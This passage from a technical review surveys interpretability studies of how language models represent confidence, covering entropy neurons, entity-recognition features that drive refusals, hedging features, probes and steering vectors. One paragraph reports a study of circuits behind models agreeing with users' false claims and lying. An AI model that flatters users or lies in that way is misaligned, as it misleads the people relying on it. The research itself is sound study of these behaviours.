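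Stolfo and colleagues then traced this neuron's activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. They disabled these heads by making them attend only to the first token of the sequence. Disabling one of the three strongest heads clearly reduced the neuron's activation. Disabling either of the other two had little effect alone but reduced the activation further when the first head was also disabled. With all three disabled, the activation fell almost to its level in the unrepeated text. In this causal chain, the heads detect repetition and activate the neuron, which flattens the prediction through the normalisation.

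On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one passage, GPT-2 mistakenly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the resulting loss. This hedging concerns the next token's probability and doesn't require any judgement about facts.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) followed up on the link to copying by testing prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5. When the model had originally given neither the learned answer nor the prompt's answer, 2.5% of cases switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% after ablating random neurons. When it had originally given the learned answer, only 0.4% switched,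 compared with 0.2% for random neurons. This is weak evidence that these neurons protect learned facts from a misleading prompt.

Even these few switches imply that entropy neurons affect some tokens more than others, because a change in sharpness alone can't change the top token. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights aren't a reliable way to identify them.

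### Calibration in the upper layers

Entropy neurons act at the very end of the network. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) examined whether calibration changes earlier. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after every layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, which corresponds to answer probability.

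In Phi-2, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. The calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers while accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Mistral models showed similar trends. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, in which the model becomes overconfident in an answer it has already reached, then less so. However, training fits the output matrix only to the last layer's vectors, so some of the high calibration error at layer 28 may come from applying that matrix to an earlier layer.

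The null space explained little of the correction. When the researchers removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of the output matrix's directions, accuracy was largely unchanged, and calibration sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They then averaged the directions in which the residual stream moved over the last three layers. Adding this average direction to the residual stream lowered the calibration error without hurting accuracy, and it also worked on questions from other datasets. The average direction was not confined to the null space, so the researchers argue that it reflects a different mechanism.

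That conclusion is uncertain because adding almost any vector makes the residual stream longer, and the normalisation then shrinks the logits. Smaller logits alone can lower the calibration error of an overconfident model. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the improvement is specific to the direction. The direction also did not transfer to Mistral or Llama 2, so what Joshi and colleagues found in Phi-2 may not be a general mechanism.

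### Learned features for known and unknown names

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept. A transcoder uses similar features to reproduce the computation of an MLP layer, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers.

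For a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction is

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

where *d* is the direction of feature *j*, *a* is how active it is (zero for most features on any given input) and *b* is a constant. Raising a feature's activity amounts to steering with its direction. Some features do the same work as entropy neurons. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), several features aligned with the null space changed the output entropy much more than random features did, apparently through the normalisation. Others in the same space had almost no effect.

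Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse, at the last token of the name. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top ones, which excluded features that responded to only one type, such as unknown songs.

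The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B. The top feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The top feature for known entities was active on the real versions.

Both features affected whether the chat version of the model answered. Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. In a separate test, the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

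The added steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, a far higher ratio than Kumaran and colleagues used. A control that steered with random features at the same strength makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but steering this strong may still produce states that never occur in normal use. The weight change is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because it removes something instead of adding a large signal.

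Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely mechanism for the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, certain heads in layers 18 and 20 move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, much like the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, so the feature may interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

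In all these results, confidence means the decision to answer or refuse. In a test closer to verbal confidence, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given entity and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted the balance only slightly in the expected direction. A feature can therefore strongly affect refusal but only weakly affect what the model reports about its own knowledge.

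A different feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, predicted errors among the questions that the model did answer, with an AUROC of 0.732. In other text, the feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". This result shows only that one can read information about correctness from the feature, as one can from a probe.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build each graph, they replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder of 30 million features and kept the attention patterns from the original run. The graph has a node for each feature and error nodes for whatever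 the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each connection shows how much one feature adds to or subtracts from another.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing features there. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

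When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. These features get input from others that are active in any user-assistant conversation, which suggests that declining to answer is the default. Features for unfamiliar names provide further input. When the prompt names Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

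The interventions mostly supported this account:

| Question | Normal response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Activate "known answer" | A seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | No refusal |
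| A paper by Josh Batson | Says it can't name one | Activate "known answer" | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually a refusal |

The third row did not fit the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get clear effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

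The last row offers an explanation for a natural error. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name weakly activated the "known answer" features although the model couldn't name one of his papers. Familiarity with the name was apparently enough to switch off the refusal. A follow-up to the Gemma work is consistent with this explanation. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, repeats the steering in several languages and finds that it still worked in Arabic when the model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

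A similar failure might explain why a model answers "architect" at all for an obscure politician, but it wouldn't explain the rating of 90, which the model writes after answering.

The graphs also contained late features that are active just before a likely token but lower its logit. One lowered the logit for "Austin" when the model was about to name the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence in the next token, as entropy neurons do, but are unsure of the features' exact role.

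### Hedging features in Qwen3-4B

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways for a model to express uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B 450 short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. In 150 stories, the clues rule out all the boxes but one, so the model should say that the pencil "is" in that box. In the other 300, the clues leave more than one possibility. Depending on the instructions, the model should then say "might", answer "I don't know" or give a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of the uncertain stories when it could say "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score.

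The researchers examined transcoder features in layers 20 to 29, using the stories that the model had worded correctly. They compared each feature's activity in certain and uncertain stories using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages in units of the feature's standard deviation. They classed features beyond 0.2 in either direction as specific to certainty or uncertainty, and the rest as shared. For the 500 most selective features, they then used attribution to estimate how much each one pushed the output towards "is" and "did" or towards "might" and "could".

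The two criteria agreed for uncertainty but not for certainty. Features specific to the uncertain stories supplied most of the push towards "might" and "could", and 15 of them accounted for half of the direct push. Features specific to the certain stories contributed almost nothing to "is", which was supported instead by many features active in both kinds of story. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the default in Qwen3-4B and that a small group of features overrides it when the clues leave room for doubt, though the model still outputs "is" if those features are too weakly active.

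The seemingly opposite default in Claude 3.5 Haiku is compatible with this result, because it concerned whether to answer questions about people and appeared only in the chat format. When the researchers gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

For the interventions, Mazzaccara and colleagues ranked features on both criteria together and took the top 20 for uncertainty. They left out features that were more active in one kind of story but pushed towards the other kind of answer, so the study doesn't show what those features do.

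| Test on uncertain stories | Strength of the 20 features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in wording | 1.5 times normal | 23 of 34 corrected |
| Errors in wording | 2.5 times normal or more | 32 of 34 corrected |
| Failures to abstain | 3 times normal | 30 of 82 became "I don't know" |
| Scores of 5 | 3 times normal | 1 of 241 fell below 5 |
| Correct wording | Half of normal | 39% still correct |
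| Correct wording | Zero | 0% still correct |

(The appendix counts 33 wording errors instead of 34.) Changing random features had no such effect. Switching off the top 20 features for certainty left all the answers to certain stories correct, which fits the idea of a broad default. It could also mean that other features can replace those 20, as in a circuit where either of two heads is enough.

The corrections are a best case, because the researchers boosted the features only on stories that the model got wrong. In practice, one would have to boost them on every question, which might make the model hedge when it should be certain. The features seem to represent more than the English words "might" and "could", since boosting them also corrected some errors in Chinese and Italian.

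The 20 features had almost no effect on numerical scores, however. Mazzaccara and colleagues note that the model already gave the score 5 an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, which left little room to change it. That may not fully explain the result. Making a lower score as likely as 5 would take a log-odds shift of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. In the errors of wording, boosting the same features raised the probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95, a shift of about 5. The comparison is rough, because an average of 0.95 can include many cases much closer to 1, but it suggests that these features affect words of doubt much more than digits, and that numerical ratings depend at least partly on other features.

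## Whether confidence and the answer come from the same components

When Qwen answers "architect" and then rates its confidence at 90, the rating could come from the components that produced "architect" or from others. If they are the same, an intervention that corrects the ratings may also change the answers. Two studies reach opposite conclusions. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's uncertainty arises in the parts of the network that recall the answer. Zhao and colleagues compared the circuit for verbal confidence with a circuit for recalling facts and found little overlap.

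### Tracing a probe beside the answer

Teplica and colleagues traced the output of a probe instead of a written rating. They had each model answer every training question 32 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the last layer's output at the final token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. If the model answered a question correctly 15 times out of 32, the probe should output 0.47. They did this for eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the probes' calibration errors were between 0.01 and 0.04.

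A probe is convenient because a single patched run gives both the probe's output *p* and the probability *m* of the correct answer's first token, at the same position. But training rewards the probe for using anything in the vector that predicts correctness, including how strongly the model favours its answer.

For the causal tracing, the researchers used questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" They replaced the embeddings of the name with zeros, then restored one location at a time. If the same components produce the answer and the confidence, they reasoned, each restoration should move both by the same proportion:

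$$\frac{\hat m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each side of the formula is a recovery, the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that a restoration closes. Suppose the probe's output is 0.7 in the clean run, 0.3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after a restoration, so half of the gap is closed. If *m* is 0.8 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, the formula predicts that *m* will also recover half of its gap, reaching 0.45 after the same restoration. The researchers used *R²* to measure how well the predictions fit. It is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

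They also set the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time to zero and compared the average effects on accuracy and on the probe. Here the prediction was

$$m_{\text{clean}} - \hat m_{\text{ablated}} = \left|p_{\text{ablated}} - p_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

where *m* is now the model's accuracy. In a third test they removed random sets of layers, each layer with a probability of 0.2, and used regression to estimate how much each one contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output.

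| Intervention | Cases | Fit (*R²*) | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring one location | 414 questions across eight models | Above 0.6 in most | 403 |
| Removing one layer | 38 pairs of a model and a question set | Median 0.33 | 36 |
| Removing random sets of layers | 32 pairs of a model and a question set | 0.06 to 0.53 | 31 |

The 38 values plotted in the appendix have a median of about 0.5, not 0.33. The restorations used questions from CounterFact and a probe trained on TriviaQA. The ablations used the other four datasets, one of them split in two.

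The last column comes from permutation tests. For each question, the researchers shuffled the values of *m* among the restored locations 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data fitted the formula as well as the real data. They shuffled each type of location separately, so that the result couldn't come just from MLP outputs carrying less information than the whole residual stream. For single-layer ablations, they shuffled the layers 10,000 times.

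Beating chance is weak evidence, and the researchers call this version of their hypothesis somewhat weak. Six of the 38 single-layer results beat chance but have a negative *R²*. The formula for ablation also ignores the direction of the probe's change, because severe damage can raise its output. If removing a layer lowered accuracy from 0.6 to 0.4 and raised the probe's output from 0.6 to 0.8, the prediction would be exact, even though confidence and accuracy had moved in opposite directions. A simpler prediction, that the probe's output after ablation equals the model's accuracy, accounts for direction and beat chance in 27 of the 38 cases.

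### Why separate components could give the same result

The probe reads confidence from the same last-layer vector that the model converts into its answer. Erasing the name at the start removes information the model needs for both the confidence and the answer, and restoring it brings both back, even if separate components compute them in between.

Suppose an invented model recalls the answer with one group of components and judges how familiar the name is with another. The groups share nothing except their input and the vector to which they write. A trace of 100 locations might then look like this:

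| Restored locations | Number | Recovery of *m* | Recovery of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name in early layers, or the last position in late layers | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated tokens | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Components that recall the answer | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Components that judge familiarity | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The formula is off by 0.8 at each of ten locations. The squared errors add up to 6.4 and the total variation is 21.6, so *R²* is 0.70. The trace would also pass the permutation test, even though no component produces both the confidence and the answer.

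The important locations in the real traces also fell mainly into two clusters, at the name in earlier layers and at the last position in later ones. A trace has high recovery in these places almost by construction, so what happens between them is more informative. There, Teplica and colleagues found that information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the last position through attention in different layers. They treat this as a small discrepancy and conclude that the probe uses the question-answering circuitry directly, but we would also expect this difference if separate heads carried the two kinds of information.

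The two quantities diverged more clearly when the question contained the answer, as in "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the correct answer below its value in the corrupted run. The researchers suggest that the model has components that stop it from copying names out of the question.

One of the ablation results also suggests that a good fit doesn't require a good probe. For Llama 2 13B on one set of science questions, *R²* was 0.84, the second-highest of the 38, but the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.501. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to questions the model gets right and wrong, and guessing scores 0.5. A probe whose output is almost always above 0.5 would also score about 0.5, even if it ranked the questions well. Removing a layer can also damage the model so badly that both numbers change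 for reasons unrelated to whether confidence and the answer come from the same components. The researchers acknowledge this limitation for early and late MLPs.

There is some evidence that familiarity is represented separately from recall. The features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma are active at the last token of the name, so restoring that token would restore them along with the facts about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found a similar signal in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Before the model began its answer, probes separated known names from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The signal was already that strong at 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the reliability of the answers changed differently with model size. However, familiarity and recall aren't fully independent, since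 Ferrando and colleagues could reduce the attention of fact-retrieving heads by steering with the unknown-name feature. A model could therefore have distinct components for the two that still influence each other.

### Prompts that change only one of the two

To separate these cases, one would need prompt pairs in which either the answer or the confidence changes, but not both:

| Names in the two prompts | Answer | Probe's output |
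|---|---|---|
| Two famous people of different religions | Changes | Stays about the same |
| A famous and an obscure person of the same religion, both answered correctly | Stays the same | Changes |

The next step would be to patch individual heads and MLPs between the two clusters. If the same ones carried the difference in both kinds of pair, that would be evidence for the shared-components hypothesis. If the two kinds depended on entirely different components, confidence and the answer would come from separate components. It would also help to trace a control probe that reads something irrelevant to confidence, such as whether the question is about a person or a company. If its output followed *m* as closely as the confidence probe's did, the high *R²* would reflect only the shared input.

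*Unsure but Certain* (2026) partly separates confidence from accuracy in a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Pushing the activations at the answer along a probe direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its answers to maths problems, but did not significantly change its accuracy. A full separation would also require an intervention that changes accuracy without changing confidence.

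*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) faced the same problem when comparing how models agree with a user's false claim and how they lie. The same heads can rank highly on two tasks by coincidence, so the study also traced the paths between heads. In Microsoft's Phi-4, restoring the shared heads recovered 90–102% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs on all three tasks, while restoring the other heads recovered almost nothing. Teplica and colleagues ran no comparable test. They ablated whole attention layers, so they couldn't distinguish the heads within them.

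### The circuits for rating and recall

Zhao and colleagues compared individual heads, but only for Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA. They traced a factual-recall circuit by the method they had used for the rating, replacing the two-set difference with the logit of an answer. The ten highest-scoring components of each circuit had a Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the number that appear on either list) of 0.18, so three of the ten were the same. For the top twenty, the index was 0.21, or seven shared components. The scores of the edges among the top ten were practically unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.004. The recall circuit ran through early and middle layers, while the rating circuit was concentrated in later ones.

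Whether an overlap of 0.18 is low depends on the comparison. It looks low next to the average of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between circuits for different tasks, although their circuits contained a larger share of the model's components, which tends to raise the overlap. But Zhao and colleagues traced one circuit for ratings that the true answer lowered and another for ratings that it raised, and the two had no top-ten components in common. If two circuits for the same rating can have an overlap of zero, an overlap of 0.18 between the confidence and recall circuits is weak evidence that they do different things.

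Circuits can also overlap little when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D should complete a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different edges, but so did repeated extractions for tokens of the same frequency. Edges found for only one frequency range also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and their method detected the difference.

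They therefore recommend running each circuit on the other's task. For confidence, this would mean keeping only the recall circuit and measuring how much of the difference in ratings remains, then doing the reverse. The calibration experiments by Zhao and colleagues can't replace this test because they changed the ten rating components only after the model had answered, so accuracy could not change.

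The choice of questions weakens the comparison further. Both circuits come from questions that Qwen answered wrongly, so the "recall" circuit describes cases like Feilden's, where recall had failed. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether they traced the logit of the wrong answer or the right one. One circuit also ends in digits and the other in words, which could account for some of the difference in the late layers. Tracing another number, such as how many letters the answer has, would show how much of the difference comes from this. Comparing neurons would also be more informative than comparing whole heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's when the circuits were made of neurons, but barely more when they were made of whole heads and MLPs.

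### Judging a question and judging an answer

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study measured. The probe estimates whether the model will answer correctly, while the rating concerns an answer that is already in the prompt. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to give both estimates, treats them as different probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, answer})$$

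Suppose a model would answer a question with "politician", which is correct, 60% of the time and "architect" 40% of the time. Its ideal confidence is 0.6 before it answers, and afterwards 1 for "politician" or 0 for "architect". The estimates are related, since the first is the average of the other two weighted by how often the model gives each answer (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0). But a good estimate before answering isn't enough to determine which answer is wrong.

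Kumaran and colleagues compare the two judgements to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. On this view, a model can use the same knowledge in two different computations. Among Gemma 3 27B's wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer tokens didn't predict whether the model would later accept the answer as correct (AUROC 0.48), but its verbal confidence did (0.74). Intervening at the token before the answer, where Teplica and colleagues' probe takes its input, didn't change Gemma's rating. If their models work as Gemma does, the signal Teplica and colleagues traced may have little effect on the written rating.

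If judging an answer works like recognition, even an accurate confidence rating could come from components that had no part in recalling the answer. That would weaken Zhao and colleagues' argument that if verbal confidence faithfully reported the model's uncertainty, its circuit should resemble the recall circuit, a premise for which they cite Teplica and colleagues. Their finding that the rating hardly responds to whether the answer is true is better evidence of a mismatch than the low overlap between the circuits.

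The two studies also used largely different questions. Teplica and colleagues dropped questions from their trace if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less, which removed cases where the model was confidently wrong. Zhao and colleagues kept only wrong answers. A model could use the same components to produce its answer and its confidence when it has learned a fact, but use different components to produce a high confidence rating when it hasn't.

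*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence ratings models gave before and after answering 1,800 questions in each subject area. The later ratings were better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings, but the gains were mostly modest outside mathematics. The two kinds of rating may therefore rely on much the same information, even if different components process it.

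The two studies differ in what they traced as well as when, which leaves two combinations untested:

| Traced quantity | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's output | Teplica and colleagues: largely shared with recall | Not compared |
| Verbal confidence | Not compared | Zhao and colleagues: little overlap with recall |

Researchers could fill in the whole table for a single model, using the same questions throughout and including both right and wrong answers. If verbal confidence shared its components with recall before the answer but not after it, timing would explain the conflict. If verbal confidence shared few components with recall at either time, while the probe shared many at both, the conflict would come from treating a probe's output and a written rating as the same thing.

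## Testing whether a probe direction is a cause

A probe can predict a confidence rating from activations that have no influence on it. An invented network with two units is enough to show how. Unit *a* is 1 on questions where the network is confident and −1 on the others. Unit *b* has the same value as *a* on 95% of questions and the opposite value on the rest. The output *y*, which stands for the rating, depends on *a* alone:

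$$y = 1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b$$

A probe that reads *b* predicts the rating with 95% accuracy, and it would do just as well on new questions, because *b* closely follows the rating. But patching *b* from 1 to −1 leaves the output at 1, because the weight from *b* to the output is zero. Patching *a* from 1 to −1 changes the output to −1.

Transformers can contain many units like *b*, because information can stay in the residual stream even if no later component reads it.

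### Readable positions that do not affect the rating

The token right after the post-answer newline in Gemma 3 27B behaves like *b*, since one can read the rating from it but steering there doesn't change it. Kumaran and colleagues could also read confidence at the earlier colon in the formatting instructions, but steering had no effect there either. They built steering vectors separately for each position, so these failures don't come from using the newline's direction in the wrong place.

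Several kinds of intervention failed at the token after the newline, which matters because a second copy of the signal can hide the effect of ablating a position, as it may have done at Magistral's newline. A second copy doesn't as easily explain why restoring this token in Gemma also failed. Intervening on one position and layer at a time could still miss an effect that needs changes in two places at once.

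The colon just before the answer affects what the model writes, because the final vector there determines the first answer token. But Kumaran and colleagues could predict verbal confidence from this position only weakly, with an *R²* of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the newline, and no intervention at the colon changed the confidence rating. Whether a position or direction is a cause therefore depends on which output one measures, since a direction that helps produce the answer "architect" may not help produce the confidence rating of 90.

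### Directions for accuracy and verbal confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar compared directions instead of positions. One kind of prompt asked the model to solve a problem, a second asked only for a rating from 0 to 100 of how sure it was that it could solve the problem, and a third asked for both. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts at each question.

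Probes could read both accuracy and verbal confidence from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with an *R²* on test questions of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for verbal confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when it writes a rating.

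They then built a steering vector for verbal confidence. They gave the model each question with 11 versions of the rating prompt, ten of which added a note such as an instruction to keep most ratings below 30. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings under 25 from the average for ratings over 75, then averaged these differences across questions to get the vector. They scaled it to a multiple of the residual stream's average norm and added it to the stream during generation.

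| Model, questions and source of the vector | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 17.8 | 48.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU, vector from MATH | 3.6 | 18.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, vector from the base model | 38.6 | 88.4 | 98.6 |

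The numbers are average ratings. A vector built from maths problems also worked on general knowledge, and vectors from base models worked on the chat versions, so the direction isn't specific to one question set or one stage of training. Only the changes within a row are comparable, because the unsteered averages differ between experiments. Llama's unsteered average on MMLU, for example, was 48.5 in the experiment that didn't transfer the vector and 18.7 in the one that did.

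Miao and Ungar compared the joint prompt with the prompt that asked only for a rating, using differences between group averages instead of probe weights. They subtracted the average activation for low-confidence questions from that for high-confidence questions, did the same for accuracy, and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions. It rose to +0.26 at layer 21 with the rating-only prompt, but was negative in every layer with the joint prompt, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

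The design doesn't support that explanation very well. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and then the solution. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written either, so written reasoning can't have contaminated them. The reversal must come from the prompt itself, for instance from how the model prepares for a task that includes solving the problem.

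### What a low cosine cannot show

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√*n* in size, which is 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream. A value below 0.04 is therefore close to what any two unrelated vectors would give. It shows that the probes' weights have little in common, but this can happen without any special separation inside the model. Even two probes for the same quantity could have a low cosine similarity if noise in the training data determined most of their weights.

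The other difficulty is that a cosine compares weights, while what matters is usually whether the probes' outputs agree. Take the network with *a* and *b* again. One probe reads only *a*, with weights (1, 0), and another reads only *b*, with weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is exactly 0, yet they give the same output on 95% of questions. The correlation between the outputs of two probes *w* and *u* is

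$$\mathrm{corr} = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, u}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}}$$

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. If *a* and *b* are each 1 half of the time, the off-diagonal entry of *Σ* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and so is the correlation. The formula reduces to the cosine only when all the activations are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is far from true in a language model.

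Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and tested ten directions for each quantity instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets of the same size. In a more useful test, they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations and retrained the verbal confidence probe, which kept 96–99% of its *R²*. When they removed the ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. Removing a quantity's own directions brought its *R²* to about zero. If the two probes had relied on correlated copies of one signal, as in the example with *a* and *b*, the accuracy directions should have predicted verbal confidence too, but they accounted for at most 5.6% of its variance.

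The two signals do seem largely distinct in these activations, but this geometry restates the model's miscalibration in terms of vectors. A good probe's output has to follow its target, so if the model's ratings barely follow its accuracy, the outputs of good probes for the two can't match closely, wherever in the network the model computes them. To show that the activations contain information about accuracy that the model doesn't use for the rating, one would have to change them along the accuracy direction and find that the rating stays the same. Miao and Ungar steered only along the direction for verbal confidence.

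### What successful steering shows

Suppose the invented network has a third unit, *d*, which is 0 on every question but has a strong connection to the output:

$$y = 1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b + 2 \cdot d$$

Adding −1 to *d* lowers the output from 1 to −1, and adding −0.5 lowers it to 0. Steering along *d* changes the output smoothly and predictably in both directions. But *d* is always 0 when nobody intervenes, so it can't explain any rating the network gives on its own. Steering shows that later parts of the network respond to a direction, but not that anything earlier in the network normally changes the activations along it.

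The steering results for verbal confidence are open to this doubt. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three quarters as long as the average residual stream vector, at least five times the proportion that Kumaran and colleagues used in their main experiments. The steering is also applied fairly late, at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen and layer 27 of 32 in Mistral, where a vector might raise the logits of high digits without acting through any assessment of the question. The ratings rise roughly in proportion to the strength, but this doesn't resolve the doubt, because the output of the invented network does the same.

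Another possibility is that the vector represents the instruction to give low numbers. Each comparison used to make the vector keeps the question the same, which cancels out its topic and difficulty, but the low and high ratings come from prompts with different notes. If so, steering with the vector would imitate the note, and the ratings the model gives without any note could depend on something else.

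Researchers can reduce these doubts by checking how far activations normally vary along the direction and whether the ratings vary with them. Copying values from real prompts also helps, because the model produces those values itself. The activation swap at the newline copied whole vectors in this way. When researchers copy only a vector's component along one direction, however, using natural values is not enough.

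### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a single direction can change the output even when neither part of that direction would do so alone. Such a patch replaces only the activation's component along a unit vector *v*:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose *b* and *d* belong to one MLP, while *a* reaches the output by another route. The source prompt has *a* = *b* = −1, the prompt that receives the patch has *a* = *b* = 1, and *d* is 0 in both. Let *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2), the direction halfway between *b* and *d*. The source activation (−1, 0) has a component of −1/√2 along *v*, and the receiving activation (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2. The difference is −√2. Patching along *v* adds this difference times *v*, which shifts each unit by −1. So *b* goes from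 1 to 0, *d* goes from 0 to −1, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

| Patch | *b* afterwards | *d* afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| *d* alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* and *d*, each with its source value | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along the sum of *b* and *d* | 0 | −1 | −1 |
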